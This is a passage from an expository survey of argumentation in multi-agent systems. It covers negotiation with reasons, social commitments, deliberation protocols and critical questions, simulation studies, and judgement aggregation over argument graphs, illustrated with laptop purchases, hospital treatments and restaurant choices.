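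Giving advice can also hurt the adviser. In the second scenario, A reconsiders all its plans whenever it accepts a suggestion from B. B receives no suggestions, so it drops a plan after each failure and never comes back to it. B can therefore run out of plans while A still has several to try. B then has to give up its goal and act only as a seller. Pasquier and colleagues regard this as a flaw in how they programmed the agents, and suggest that B should keep its last plan.

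Even when both agents can advise, a suggestion occasionally does harm. Suppose each agent has three plans, and a deal is possible only when both are on their third. Without advice, they work down their lists together and reach the deal. If B persuades A to try its third plan early, A has moved on to another by the time B reaches its own, and they never find the deal. An agent can also get stuck in a loop, with each suggestion reversing the effect of the last, so the program detects loops and returns to plain bargaining.

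The published averages don't fully match the text. The buyer gained 13.4 extra goals per hundred when both agents undervalued, but only 4.3 when the buyer undervalued and the seller made errors of any kind. That implies a loss when the seller overvalued, yet Pasquier and colleagues report that reasons never made the buyer worse off. The direction of the main effect seems secure, but the exact sizes are less certain.

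Asking for reasons also took more messages, but the larger computing problem for both kinds of agent was the number of plans, which grows exponentially with the number of alternatives for each goal.

All these results assume that agents are sincere and trust one another. When B says a plan is cheaper, A adjusts its estimates to agree, even though B chose which plan to mention based on its own profit. Pasquier and colleagues list several ways to cheat, including inventing a goal, hiding one and recommending a plan that isn't really cheaper. They could not prove that honesty is an agent's best policy, but they also found no simple lie that clearly benefits the liar, and they argue that the model's complexity would make such a lie hard to work out. This is weak protection, since a dealer needs no complicated reasoning to recommend the product with the highest margin.

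### Arguing about who owes what

Agents can also disagree about their obligations to each other. *Dialogue Games that Agents Play within a Society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) studies these disagreements using *social commitments*, in which one agent owes another an action and has to pay a penalty for not performing it. The commitments come with roles. For example, a student owes a supervisor a thesis, and the supervisor owes the student comments on it.

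A commitment can change the outcome of a negotiation. Suppose an agent normally charges 1,000 pounds for a job and a customer offers it 600. If the agent would owe that customer a penalty of 500 for refusing, accepting is worth 1,100 to it, so it takes the job. But if it doesn't know the customer's role, and so doesn't know about the commitment, it will refuse the job and pay no penalty. The customer expected 500, so it asks for a justification. Each agent states which roles it thinks the two of them hold and what follows from those roles. When they compare the two accounts, they find the missing role, and the first agent corrects its records.

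Karunatillake and colleagues ran experiments with 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 jobs that paid about 1,000 pounds on average. Agents differed in their skills and had to hire one another. They removed between 0% and 100% of the agents' knowledge about roles, and averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared agents that claimed penalties and accepted whatever they received with agents that argued when the payment looked wrong.

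The agents' total earnings fell as they knew less, but fell more slowly when they argued. In one setting, they started with 60% of the information about roles and had about 90% by the end. With half the information missing, arguing also cut the number of negotiation messages by 12%, from about 335,000 to about 294,000. The arguments themselves took only a few hundred messages, and each correction helped in every later negotiation between the same agents.

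Arguing made no difference when agents had perfect information, because they had nothing to correct, or when they had no information about roles, because they never expected a penalty and so never noticed that one was missing. The advantage of arguing also shrank when there were more commitments to draw on. With 20 roles instead of 3, an agent that didn't know about one commitment could usually rely on another, and arguing helped noticeably only when 80% to 90% of the information was missing.

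Further experiments changed when the agents argued and what they argued about:

- **Asking early.** The efficiency of arguing early, mentioned above, showed up here when agents asked for the reason after the first refusal instead of the last. They earned about the same with fewer messages. A seller's reason often included its asking price, so the buyer could go straight to that price and skip a series of low offers.
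- **Hiding roles.** Some agents kept quiet about a role if it would cost them more in obligations than it brought in rights. The group earned slightly less and sent more messages, especially when 70% or more of the information was missing. The experiment measured only the group's total, so it doesn't reveal whether the agents that hid their roles came out ahead.
- **Trading commitments.** Some agents could give up a right they didn't need in return for a larger penalty on one they did. The share of jobs completed rose from 61.5% to 69.4% when they traded rights from the same time slot, and to 71.9% when they could also trade rights from later ones. Messages fell by 10.1% and 13.8%.

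The agents that made these gains were honest, and they had an unusually reliable way of settling arguments, because the program looked up the truth when two agents disagreed about a role. Karunatillake and colleagues tested what happens when this procedure fails to reach a verdict, and found that arguing still raised earnings when 80% of disputes remained unresolved. They did not test wrong verdicts, which could spread false information through the group just as efficiently.

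### Arguing or looking elsewhere

In the simulation by Karunatillake and Jennings described above, arguing was worthwhile when agents knew few possible partners and wasteful when they knew many. Agents that always tried someone else began to outperform agents that always argued when each knew only four to six of a possible 25 sellers of each service.

The design helps explain why. An agent that "argued" made a series of offers to one seller. After each refusal, the seller either said it was busy or stated its minimum price, and it could suggest other times when it was free. An agent that "evaded" made a single offer at the highest price it could afford and moved on if the seller refused.

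Agents that argued therefore tended to settle at lower prices. Their agreements were more likely to be cancelled, because sellers could withdraw without penalty when someone offered more. With all 25 sellers available, agents that always argued had 4,731 conflicts, compared with 3,545 for agents that argued only with the last seller on their list. Many of the additional conflicts came from cancelled agreements. A cancellation fee might have removed much of this disadvantage, so the result reflects the lack of a fee as much as the use of arguments.

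Agents that argued with the first seller and then evaded had the lowest delay penalties, at 14,874 pounds, compared with 15,801 for those that argued last. But they sent about 38,600 messages, 10,000 more than the agents that argued last. Which order is better depends on whether lower delay penalties matter more than fewer messages.

Karunatillake and Jennings also ran their strategies with the reasons and suggestions removed, so that sellers answered only yes or no. The agents then needed more messages, especially those that haggled most. This comparison isolates the value of the reasons better than the others because the agents' behaviour was otherwise the same. It supports the narrow conclusion that a seller who explains a refusal saves a buyer from making useless offers.

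### How good were the alternatives?

One objection to all these experiments is that the agents without arguments were not very capable. Pasquier and colleagues used a basic concession rule, and a better bargainer might have closed some of the deals that theirs missed. They reply that the rule doesn't affect whether a deal is possible. If the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, no method of exchanging offers can produce a deal, and if the ranges overlap, any reasonable method will find one.

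The reply is correct for a fixed set of items, but an agent can also change which items it bargains for. In the example with agents A and B, the final swap was already possible before either agent changed its mind. A valued the three items it would give up at 1,039 and the three it would receive at 856, so it needed at least 183 in money. B valued the same items at 1,035 and 825, so it could pay up to 210. At a price of 200, A would have reached its goal for 1,192, less than the 1,200 it paid on its own. The agents missed this deal because each worked down its own list of plans, and they never considered the two plans that this swap required at the same time. An agent that made offers for several plans at once could have found the deal without asking about anyone's goals.

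Agents that accept a suggestion can also reconsider plans they had dropped, while agents that negotiate without arguments never do. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would let both kinds of agent go through their plans again.

The experiments on social commitments have a similar weakness. The agents that didn't argue had no way of learning about roles, so they kept making the same mistakes until the end. A public list of who holds which role would have corrected those mistakes without argument. Schools and companies often have such a list. Argument has a clearer advantage when nobody can compile the list, or when people dispute what it should contain.

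If researchers compare two negotiation methods only with each other, they can't tell how close the better one came to the best possible deal. Först, Rettinger and Nickles, in *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, compare agents that argue with agents that only make proposals, and use solution concepts from game theory as the benchmark for both. This requires a problem small enough to calculate the solution, but the case for argument is usually that real negotiations are too large and too poorly understood for that.

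## Deliberating about a joint course of action

A group that deliberates shares a goal, such as curing a patient or finding somewhere to eat, and has to agree on one way to reach it. In the laptop sale, by contrast, the dealer and the school wanted different things from the same deal.

*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) sets two conditions that distinguish deliberation from other kinds of dialogue. No participant starts out committed to an answer, which rules out persuasion. Participants may judge the options by different standards, but they aren't protecting private interests, which rules out negotiation. On this definition, agents that are unwilling to share information or preferences are negotiating. Later designs are less strict, and their agents share a goal but also want an outcome that suits them individually.

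Hitchcock and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to propose an action before it has an acceptable argument for it, which many designers do not allow. Their reason is that the best option for a group can look poor to every member, because each knows only part of the case for it. For example, one doctor may know that a drug is safe for the patient's kidneys and another that the pharmacy can get it by tonight, but neither would suggest the drug on their own. Hitchcock and colleagues also want to allow whimsical proposals, since a bad idea can prompt someone else to think of a good one.

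### Eight stages

Their framework divides a deliberation into eight stages:

| Stage | What the participants do |
|---|---|
| Open | One raises a question about what to do, and at least one other joins |
| Inform | They discuss the question, the goals, the constraints, the relevant facts and the criteria for judging options |
| Propose | They suggest actions |
| Consider | They assess the proposals by those criteria |
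| Revise | They change a proposal, goal or criterion in response, or look up missing facts |
| Recommend | One puts an action forward for decision, and the others accept it or don't |
| Confirm | Each participant repeats its acceptance |
| Close | Participants withdraw, and the dialogue ends when fewer than two remain |

Participants can move between stages in almost any order and repeat any stage except the opening as often as they like. Some discussion of the problem must come before the first proposal, and a proposal must come before any assessment. Once everyone has confirmed an action, the dialogue must close. Only the opening and closing stages are compulsory, so a deliberation can end without a decision.

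The Revise stage draws on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who described how people respond to an objection by changing the proposal or re-examining its assumptions. If critics of a law allowing euthanasia say that malicious relatives could abuse it, its supporters can add a requirement that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance. In the persuasion game described earlier, the same objection would count only as an attack to defeat.

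Hitchcock and colleagues illustrate the stages with three participants who discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. Two of them suggest the degree of risk and the economic cost as criteria. One proposes a ban on sales and another proposes doing nothing. The ban scores well on risk and badly on cost, so its proposer suggests limiting the use of phones instead. Another participant then adds feasibility as a criterion and objects that limits would be impractical. The proposer responds by stating a preference for the ban over the limits. The rules permit this because somebody has assessed both options, but nobody could yet state a preference about doing nothing. The example ends before anyone makes a recommendation.

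Decisions must be unanimous. When one participant recommends an action, all the others must endorse it, so anyone who stays silent blocks it. Hitchcock and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity and planned to add majority voting. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, is a later journal version that gives the full rules.

The framework lets participants state their assessments but gives no method for weighing them. Kok, Meyer and colleagues complain in *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* that the resulting conflicts remain largely unresolved. To resolve them, a program needs a definition of what an argument for an action consists of and what counts against one.

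### A scheme for arguing about actions

*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) uses a five-part template for arguments about what to do: in the current *circumstances*, we should perform an *action*, which will have a *result*, which will achieve a *goal*, which will promote a *value*. Suppose two agents at a hospital have to choose a treatment for a patient. One might argue that the patient has an infection (circumstances), so the hospital should give treatment a1 (action). The patient will then be well in two weeks, with a mild rash and a small bill (result). The infection will be gone (goal), and the hospital will have saved money (value).

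The template separates the result, the goal and the value because people can disagree about each. The result includes everything that changes, wanted or not. The goal is the part of the result the group aims for, and the value is a reason to welcome the change. Two agents can share the goal of clearing the infection and still prefer different treatments, because one cares most about cost and the other about safety.

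Each argument built from the template holds only until somebody challenges it successfully. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen *critical questions* that can do so, and sort them into three stages of reasoning:

| Stage | Critical questions | Example of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Does the action have the stated result? Does the result include the goal? Does the goal promote the value? Are the circumstances, the action and the result possible? Can anyone achieve the goal? Is the value legitimate? | "That drug doesn't work on this strain" |
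| Establishing the facts | Are the circumstances as described? Will the other agents do their part? | "The patient won't take a tablet every six hours" |
| Choosing an action | Is there another way to reach the same result, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that harms the same value, or a different one? Does it also promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | "The other treatment clears the infection too" |

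An agent can ask a question with more or less force. For example, it can deny that action a1 saves money, or make the stronger claim that a1 wastes money.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added the question about whether the other agents will do their part, which was not among the sixteen in Atkinson's earlier work. They needed it because they had begun to generate the arguments from a map of the situation. The map shows the possible states of the world, with arrows for the joint actions that lead from one to another. An arrow represents what all the agents do together, so no agent can choose it alone. Each arrow is also labelled, for every value, with + if the change promotes it, − if it harms it and = if it makes no difference. A program can then derive arguments from the map. If an action leads from the present state to one in which the goal holds, each + on the arrow gives an argument for the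 action and each − gives an argument against it.

This first version looked only one step ahead, so it would miss that a treatment could make next year's infection harder to cure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended it to later consequences in *Taking the Long View*. *States, goals and values* then improved how goals are handled, so that agents can record a disagreement about what counts as achieving one. The added detail gives agents more questions to ask, and *Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans* addresses how to choose among them when discussing a whole plan.

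### From questions to attacks

Black and Atkinson, in *Agreeing what to do*, turn part of this scheme into a protocol for two agents. They assume that the agents have already formulated the problem and settled the facts, so only the choice of action remains. An argument then needs just four parts: an action, the goal, a value, and a sign that shows whether the action promotes the value (+) or harms it (−). The critical questions produce three kinds of attack:

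- An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action. The attack runs one way.
- Arguments for different actions attack each other.
- Two arguments for the same action attack each other if they appeal to different values.

Each agent's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed, as in the value-based frameworks described earlier, except that when two arguments attack each other, an attack succeeds only if the attacker's value ranks strictly higher. If two arguments support different actions because each would save money, neither argument defeats the other, and the agent can choose either action. But an objection that an action wastes money defeats the argument that it saves money, because that attack is not mutual.

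Black and Atkinson treat two reasons for the same action as conflicting, which seems odd. They explain that an agent may accept one reason for a plan and reject another, and that its reaction reveals which values it cares about. The drawback is that reasons can't be combined, so three moderately good reasons for a treatment can't outweigh one reason based on a more important value.

An action is *agreeable* to an agent if at least one argument for it is acceptable, given the agent's own arguments and everything the other agent has said. The protocol forbids repeating an argument. An agent may agree to an action after the other has argued for it or has just agreed to it. Two agreements in a row to the same action end the dialogue successfully, and two passes in a row end it in failure. Each agent's strategy is to make the first of these moves that it can:

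1. Agree to an action it finds agreeable.
2. Give an argument for an action it finds agreeable.
3. Give an argument against an action it doesn't find agreeable.
4. Pass.

### Choosing between two treatments

Agent 1 ranks cost above safety, and agent 2 ranks safety above cost. They know three arguments between them:

- P, known to agent 1: treatment a1 saves money. (a1, cost, +)
- Q, known to agent 2: treatment a2 is safer. (a2, safety, +)
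- N, known to agent 2: a1 turns out to cost more, because the patient will need daily blood tests. (a1, cost, −)

| Move | Utterance | Agreeable to agent 1 | Agreeable to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | – | a1 | a2 |
| 1 | Agent 1 gives P | a1 | a2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 gives Q | a1 | a2 |
| 3 | Agent 1 passes | a1 | a2 |
| 4 | Agent 2 gives N | a2 | a2 |
| 5 | Agent 1 agrees to a2 | a2 | a2 |
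| 6 | Agent 2 agrees to a2 | a2 | a2 |

After move 2, both agents know P and Q, which attack each other. For agent 1, P defeats Q because cost matters more to it than safety. For agent 2, Q defeats P. Agent 1 has no more arguments, so it passes. If agent 2 had nothing to add, it would also pass, and the dialogue would fail.

But agent 2 still has N, which attacks P and is based on the same value, so the attack succeeds even for an agent that puts cost first. Once N has defeated P, agent 1 accepts no argument against Q, and a2 becomes agreeable. Agent 1 has changed its choice without changing its ranking of values or learning how agent 2 ranks them.

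N works only because it appeals to a value that agent 1 ranks at least as high as cost. If agent 2 had objected instead that a1 was dangerous, agent 1 would have kept a1 and the two would have reached an impasse. An agent that wants to change another's mind therefore has to argue from the other's values.

In their restaurant example, Black and Atkinson show that two agents can also agree for different reasons. Agent 1 cares most about distance, and agent 2 about cost. Agent 2 suggests a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. Agent 1 replies that the Italian restaurant is cheap too, without mentioning that it is nearby. They agree on the Italian, agent 1 because of the distance and agent 2 because of the price.

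### When the agents miss the best choice

Black and Atkinson show that every dialogue under this protocol and strategy ends. If a dialogue succeeds, the chosen action is agreeable to both agents when it ends. If some action is agreeable to both agents at that point, the dialogue succeeds. Whether an action is agreeable depends on what each agent knows at the end, which may be less than the two know together.

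In the hospital example, nobody has mentioned what a2 costs. Suppose agent 2 knows that a2 is also expensive. Agent 2 puts safety first, so it still finds a2 agreeable, and its strategy is to object only to actions it doesn't find agreeable. So agent 2 tells no lie but doesn't mention the cost, and agent 1, which cares most about cost, agrees to an expensive treatment.

Black and Atkinson, in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, construct a case in which both sides lose. Their version is abstract, but the same pattern could arise between two friends, Ann and Ben, who are choosing a restaurant:

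- Ann knows that the Italian is nearby and that the Chinese is noisy. She ranks vegetarian food first, then cost, distance and quiet.
- Ben knows that the Chinese is cheap and that it serves nothing vegetarian. He ranks quiet first, then cost, distance and vegetarian food.

Ben suggests the Chinese restaurant because it is cheap, and Ann agrees. She doesn't mention the noise because she doesn't mind it, and he doesn't mention the menu because he eats anything. If they had shared everything they knew, each would have rejected the Chinese restaurant and accepted the Italian one. Black and Atkinson conclude that the strategy is unsuitable when agents must find the best choice, but may be good enough when they only need to agree on something. If the agents are choosing a treatment, a designer would do better to make them disclose every objection they know of, including those they don't hold themselves.

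The order of arguments can also prevent an agreement. Suppose agent 2 has two reasons for an action, and agent 1 has an objection that outranks one of them but not the other. If agent 2 gives the weaker reason first, agent 1 replies with its objection. That objection may change agent 2's mind, so agent 2 never gives the stronger reason and both agents give up.

To reduce this risk, Black and Atkinson let each agent estimate which value is likely to persuade the other. In their example, one agent suggests a restaurant because it wants company on Saturday. The other objects that the restaurant is too far away. The first agent lowers its estimate of how persuasive company will be and suggests a picnic because the spot is nearby. The other replies that it has been on a picnic recently. The first agent then argues that a picnic is cheap, although it ranks money last among its own values, and the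 other agrees.

A good estimate can't help when no action would be agreeable to both agents, even after they have shared all their arguments. In that case, Black and Atkinson suggest a further dialogue about the values themselves. If one agent ranks three values in the order A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, each could move B to the top to reach an agreement. This would be close to a negotiation, since each agent gives up a preference in return for the other doing the same.

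### Testing the protocol by simulation

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated this protocol about 1.8 million times to find out how often the arguments help. They varied the number of actions and the number of values, each from 2 to 10 in steps of two. They also varied the number of arguments from 2 up to the maximum of one for and one against each action on each value, which is 200 arguments with ten actions and ten values. They ran each combination 1,000 times. In every run, a program created the arguments at random, gave half to each agent and ranked each agent's values at random.

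The method used for comparison involves no arguments. Each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable before any discussion, and the result is whatever appears on both lists.

They scored an agreed action 3 if both agents would have found it agreeable knowing every argument from their combined knowledge, 2 if only one would have, and 1 if neither would have. Failure to agree scored 0.

The method without arguments failed to find a shared action more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded. Whenever the agents' lists overlapped, the dialogue also reached an agreement, though Black and Bentley haven't proved that it always will. The method without arguments produced the better outcome in fewer than 3% of runs.

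The dialogue's advantage depended on the size of the problem. With only two actions, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won. Black and Bentley point out that this matters because arguing takes more computation. A designer could have the agents compare lists first, which takes almost no computation, and start a dialogue only if the lists don't overlap or the decision is important enough to check.

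Dialogues also grew longer as the number of arguments increased. Black and Bentley describe this growth as exponential, although it was closer to linear when there were many values. The average length stayed between roughly 3 and 13 moves because the agents stop as soon as they agree.

When more than about 80% of the possible arguments existed (95% with two values), any agreement reached was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full knowledge. If every possible argument exists, each claim that an action promotes a value is defeated by an objection that it harms the same value, so no action is agreeable to a fully informed agent. But two agents who each have half the arguments can still agree before either raises the decisive objections. Such an agreement scores 1, compared with 0 for no agreement, so some of the dialogue's lead may come from agreements that both agents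 would reject if they knew all the arguments.

Another feature of the scoring favours the dialogue. When the two lists shared several actions, Black and Bentley scored the method without arguments on the worst of them, because that method has no way of choosing among them. A real group would sometimes choose a better action than the worst.

They acknowledge that their random scenarios may not resemble any real decision. Objections were as common as supporting arguments, and each agent always had half the knowledge. In a hospital, a specialist may know nearly everything relevant, and asking the specialist might then be the best method.

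The experiment also compares the dialogue with only one alternative, and a weak one. Two cooperative agents could instead tell each other everything they know and choose the action that scores best. This method could never do worse than the dialogue, because the scoring uses the agents' combined knowledge. The dialogue's advantage would then have to be that it needs fewer messages or keeps some knowledge private. With 200 arguments, a dialogue of a dozen moves would need considerably fewer messages, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse the chosen actions are than those the agents would choose by sharing everything.

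### Structured arguments and more than two agents

Kok and colleagues adapted Prakken's persuasion game, described earlier, for groups. Each proposal starts its own tree of questions, arguments and counterarguments, and the rules that decide whether a claim is in or out also apply to proposals. An argument for a proposal must show how the proposal would achieve the shared goal. A move counts as surrendered only when every agent has given way on it. The dialogue ends when all the agents pass in turn and the first passes again.

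In their example, three agents look for a restaurant that they will all enjoy:

- **The pizzeria.** One agent says the pizzas are tasty. Another replies that the toppings are dull and, when asked why, says that the menu hasn't changed for a long time. Nobody answers this, so the proposal is out.
- **The bistro.** One agent recommends the steaks, and another objects that the bistro no longer serves them. But the third agent has recommended the seafood, so the proposal is still in.
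- **The pub.** One agent rejects it and nobody defends it, so it is out.

Here only the bistro is left. When several proposals remain, the agents' stated preferences can help decide among them. Kok and colleagues also allow for a vote or a decision by someone in authority.

In *Testing the Benfits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012) then tested whether such arguments improve decisions. They used a simple form of ASPIC, the predecessor of ASPIC+, with the same three kinds of attack. Their scenarios were less arbitrary than Black and Bentley's. A program gave agents roles with typical goals and options, built chains of rules that linked the options to the goals, and added facts that could break each chain.

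Over 1,000 scenarios, they compared agents that argued with agents that could only propose options and reject them. They measured the number of moves and the total benefit of the outcome to all the agents, which they call shared utility:

| Strategy | Average moves | Average shared utility |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | About 26 | About 10 |
| Proposing and rejecting | About 14 | About 5 |

Arguing doubled the benefit and nearly doubled the number of moves. Agents that could not argue did badly largely because they often rejected every proposal, which left the group with no decision and a utility of zero. Arguing let agents defend a rejected proposal and bring it back.

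Kok and colleagues then added a third strategy, in which agents proposed every option they knew and never rejected any. They expected it to do worse because these agents didn't select the options they preferred, but its average utility was very similar to that of the agents that argued. In these scenarios, dropping the vetoes helped about as much as arguing did. Kok and colleagues reply that arguing still suits agents with interests of their own, and that it leaves a record of which proposals were clearly wrong and why. That record could help a hospital that has to justify its choice, but the experiment didn't measure this benefit.

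*On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogues* (2012) reports a more favourable result. In its tests, templates for arguments about plans, goals and norms helped agents share the relevant information about their conflicts and resolve those conflicts more effectively.

None of the Black and Bentley or Kok comparisons included a vote, though Black and Bentley planned to add one later. The hospital example suggests that the result would depend on when the agents voted. Before talking, the two agents would split one to one. If a third agent also ranked cost first and knew only P, a1 would win two to one, and the hospital would pay for the blood tests. After agent 2 gives N, all three would vote for a2.

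## Combining a group's judgements and measuring its agreement

Participants in a discussion can hear every argument and still disagree about which ones to accept. A vote on the action, like the one at the hospital, decides what the group will do but doesn't establish its reasons. Courts and hiring committees also have to give reasons, so they need a way to combine their members' views of the arguments.

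### Merging graphs, combining verdicts and voting on arguments

The right method depends on what the participants disagree about. If they disagree about which arguments attack which, a program can merge their graphs. Sylvie Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed in 2007 to look for the graphs that differ least, in total, from those of the participants. When everyone knows the same arguments, this can amount to keeping each attack that a majority recognises. The result may not resemble anyone's opinion:

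| Participant | Attacks in this participant's graph | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* attacks *a*, *a* attacks *b* | *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* | *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *a* | *a*, *b* |
| Merged by majority | *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *a* | None |

Two of the three participants accept each argument. But the attacks in the merged graph form a cycle, and no argument is acceptable under grounded or preferred semantics.

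If the participants share one graph but evaluate it differently, a program can combine their verdicts instead. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, compare this to a jury. The lawyers have already presented the arguments, and the jurors only judge them. Each member marks every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, and a member's verdicts are *coherent* if they follow these rules:

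- Accept an argument exactly when you reject everything that attacks it.
- Reject an argument exactly when you accept something that attacks it.
- Otherwise, leave it undecided.

In a large online debate, few people will judge the whole graph. João Leite and João Martins proposed in 2011 that users vote for or against individual arguments. An argument's share of favourable votes becomes its starting strength, which its attackers then reduce. If 8 of 10 voters favour a claim and 6 of 10 favour the only argument against it, the claim's final strength is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. DF-QuAD, described earlier, gives the same figure when an argument has no supporters. The method requires little from each voter, but it measures how popular the arguments are. A well-supported objection may attract few votes because few people have read it.

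### A majority that contradicts itself

Combining verdicts looks like the most straightforward of these tasks, since a group could take a majority vote on each argument. Suppose three school governors, Amir, Beth and Carl, are considering some cheap refurbished laptops:

- *p*: The batteries are worn out. (Rival: they are fine, because they passed the dealer's test.)
- *q*: The dealer is about to close, so the warranty is worthless. (Rival: the dealer is sound, because its accounts are healthy.)
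- *r*: Buy the laptops, because they are cheap.

Arguments *p* and *q* each attack *r*, and each of them also attacks its own rival and is attacked by it.

| Governor | *p* (batteries) | *q* (warranty) | *r* (buy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Beth | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Carl | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Each governor's judgements are consistent, but the majority's judgements are not. A majority rejects each of the two objections to the purchase, yet a majority also opposes buying. If a parent asked why, the governors could not give a reason that most of them believe.

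Legal scholars found this problem in courts before anyone studied it in argument graphs. It belongs to *judgement aggregation*, the mathematical theory of combining opinions on connected questions. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) introduces the theory. *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (Caminada and Pigozzi) illustrates the problem with three European leaders who will nationalise a bank only if its survival is critical and the takeover is legal. One majority thinks the bank's survival is critical and another thinks the takeover is legal, but a third majority votes against nationalisation.

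Awad and colleagues prove that under majority voting, if more members accept an argument than reject it or leave it undecided, the group will never also accept one of its attackers. If nobody may answer "undecided" and no vote is tied, the only remaining kind of incoherence is the governors' mistake of rejecting an argument without accepting any of its attackers.

### Why a better voting rule will not fix it

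The problem extends beyond majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when the questions are logically connected, no rule can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and always produce a consistent result.

Awad and colleagues prove similar results for argument graphs, where a group can also remain undecided. One uses the governors' graph. For any group whose size is a multiple of three, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

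- It works for all coherent verdicts that don't produce a tie.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all arguments alike.
- Its result is coherent.
- It never gives an argument a verdict that no member gave it.

In the proof, each of *p*, *q* and *r* has one vote for and two against, so a rule that treats all members equally and all arguments equally must give all three the same verdict. It can't accept all three, because *p* attacks *r*, or reject all three, because *r* would then have no accepted attacker. The only verdict left is "undecided", which none of the governors chose.

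Another of their results can be shown with only two members. Suppose one wants to buy from a dealer in Leeds and the other from a dealer in Cardiff. The two plans attack each other, and both attack a third option, keeping the old laptops for another year. Both members reject the third option, so a rule that preserves unanimous judgements must reject it too. But a rule that treats all members and all arguments alike must reach the same verdict on both plans. It can't accept both, because they attack each other, and if it accepts neither, the group has no accepted argument against keeping the old laptops.

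### Ways out

Each solution gives up one of these conditions. Caminada and Pigozzi give up decisiveness. They describe their *sceptical* operator as a meeting in two phases. The chair first records a group verdict wherever the members are unanimous and marks everything else undecided. The chair then withdraws any acceptance or rejection that the remaining verdicts no longer justify, and repeats this until all those left are justified.

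The result is coherent in that the group can justify everything it accepts or rejects, and it never contradicts a member. But the governors are not unanimous about anything, so they end with no verdicts. In the dispute over Leeds and Cardiff, the chair first records that everyone rejects keeping the old laptops, which is the only question the members agree on, but then has to withdraw this because the group accepts neither alternative. A *credulous* version also records a verdict when some members hold it and the rest are undecided, but this would help neither group because nobody in them is undecided.

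Caminada and Pigozzi accept this caution because they want every member to be able to defend the group's decision without arguing against their own beliefs. They change the bank example so that the majority's verdicts are consistent but one leader, Jean-Claude, still favours nationalisation. In their view, being outvoted by two intelligent colleagues doesn't oblige him to change his mind. Awad and colleagues answer that in many settings people expect to disagree with their group at times. The sceptical operator also gives each member a veto, and if the group does nothing when it has no verdict, the veto favours whoever prefers things as they are.

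A *supermajority* rule requires less than unanimity. For the governors' graph, the threshold has to be above two thirds, so three governors would have to be unanimous and ten would need seven votes. If more than two thirds of a group rejected each of *p*, *q* and *r*, fewer than a third could accept each one. These three minorities would add up to less than the whole group, so at least one member would have to reject all three, which no coherent member does. By the same reasoning, a proposal with four open objections would need a threshold above four fifths.

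Even then, the group may lack a shared reason for its decision. If four of the ten governors object to the batteries, four object to the warranty and two object to neither, the group rejects the purchase by eight votes to two, but neither objection has enough votes for the group to accept or reject it.

The group can also *order the issues*, so that earlier votes settle later ones. If the governors vote on the batteries and the warranty first, they reject both objections and have to buy the laptops, although only Carl wants them. If they vote on the purchase first, they reject it. If they then vote on the batteries, they reject that objection too and have to accept the one about the warranty, although only Beth believes it. If they vote on the warranty second instead, they have to accept the objection about the batteries. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide whether the governors buy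 the laptops and, if they don't, which objection becomes the official reason.

Voting on the reasons first makes sense when other people will rely on them, as with a court's ruling. A group that only has to act can vote on the action and record each member's reasons separately. Either way, the group should decide the order before anyone knows how the members will vote.

Some graphs need none of these remedies. Awad and colleagues show that voting argument by argument always gives a coherent result, apart from ties, when each argument has at most one attacker whose status is open to dispute. A program can check whether a graph meets this condition before the vote. The governors would have had no difficulty if the batteries had been the only objection.

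### Measuring how far a group agrees

A group may not need a joint verdict if its members are close enough to act together. Kampik and Nieves define *degrees of agreement* to measure this. They start with how satisfied an agent would be with a candidate position:

satisfaction = (arguments that both include + arguments that both leave out) ÷ arguments under discussion

If an agent has several acceptable positions, the program uses whichever is closest to the candidate. It then tries every possible set of the arguments under discussion as a candidate and records the best result on three measures:

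- *Minimal agreement* is the satisfaction of the least satisfied agent.
- *Mean agreement* is the average satisfaction.
- *Median agreement* is the satisfaction of the agent in the middle when the program ranks them.

The bursar, the head of computing and the deputy head, who ranked their values differently in an earlier example, accepted {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Here *a* was to buy refurbished laptops, *b* to buy new ones, *c* an objection to late delivery and *d* a defence of it. Four of the sixteen candidates give these results:

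| Candidate | Bursar | Head of computing | Deputy head | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *d*} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| {*b*, *d*} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| {*a*, *c*, *d*} | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| {*d*} | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

No other candidate does better than the bursar's position on any of the three measures, so the group's minimal agreement is 0.5 and its mean and median agreement are both 0.75.

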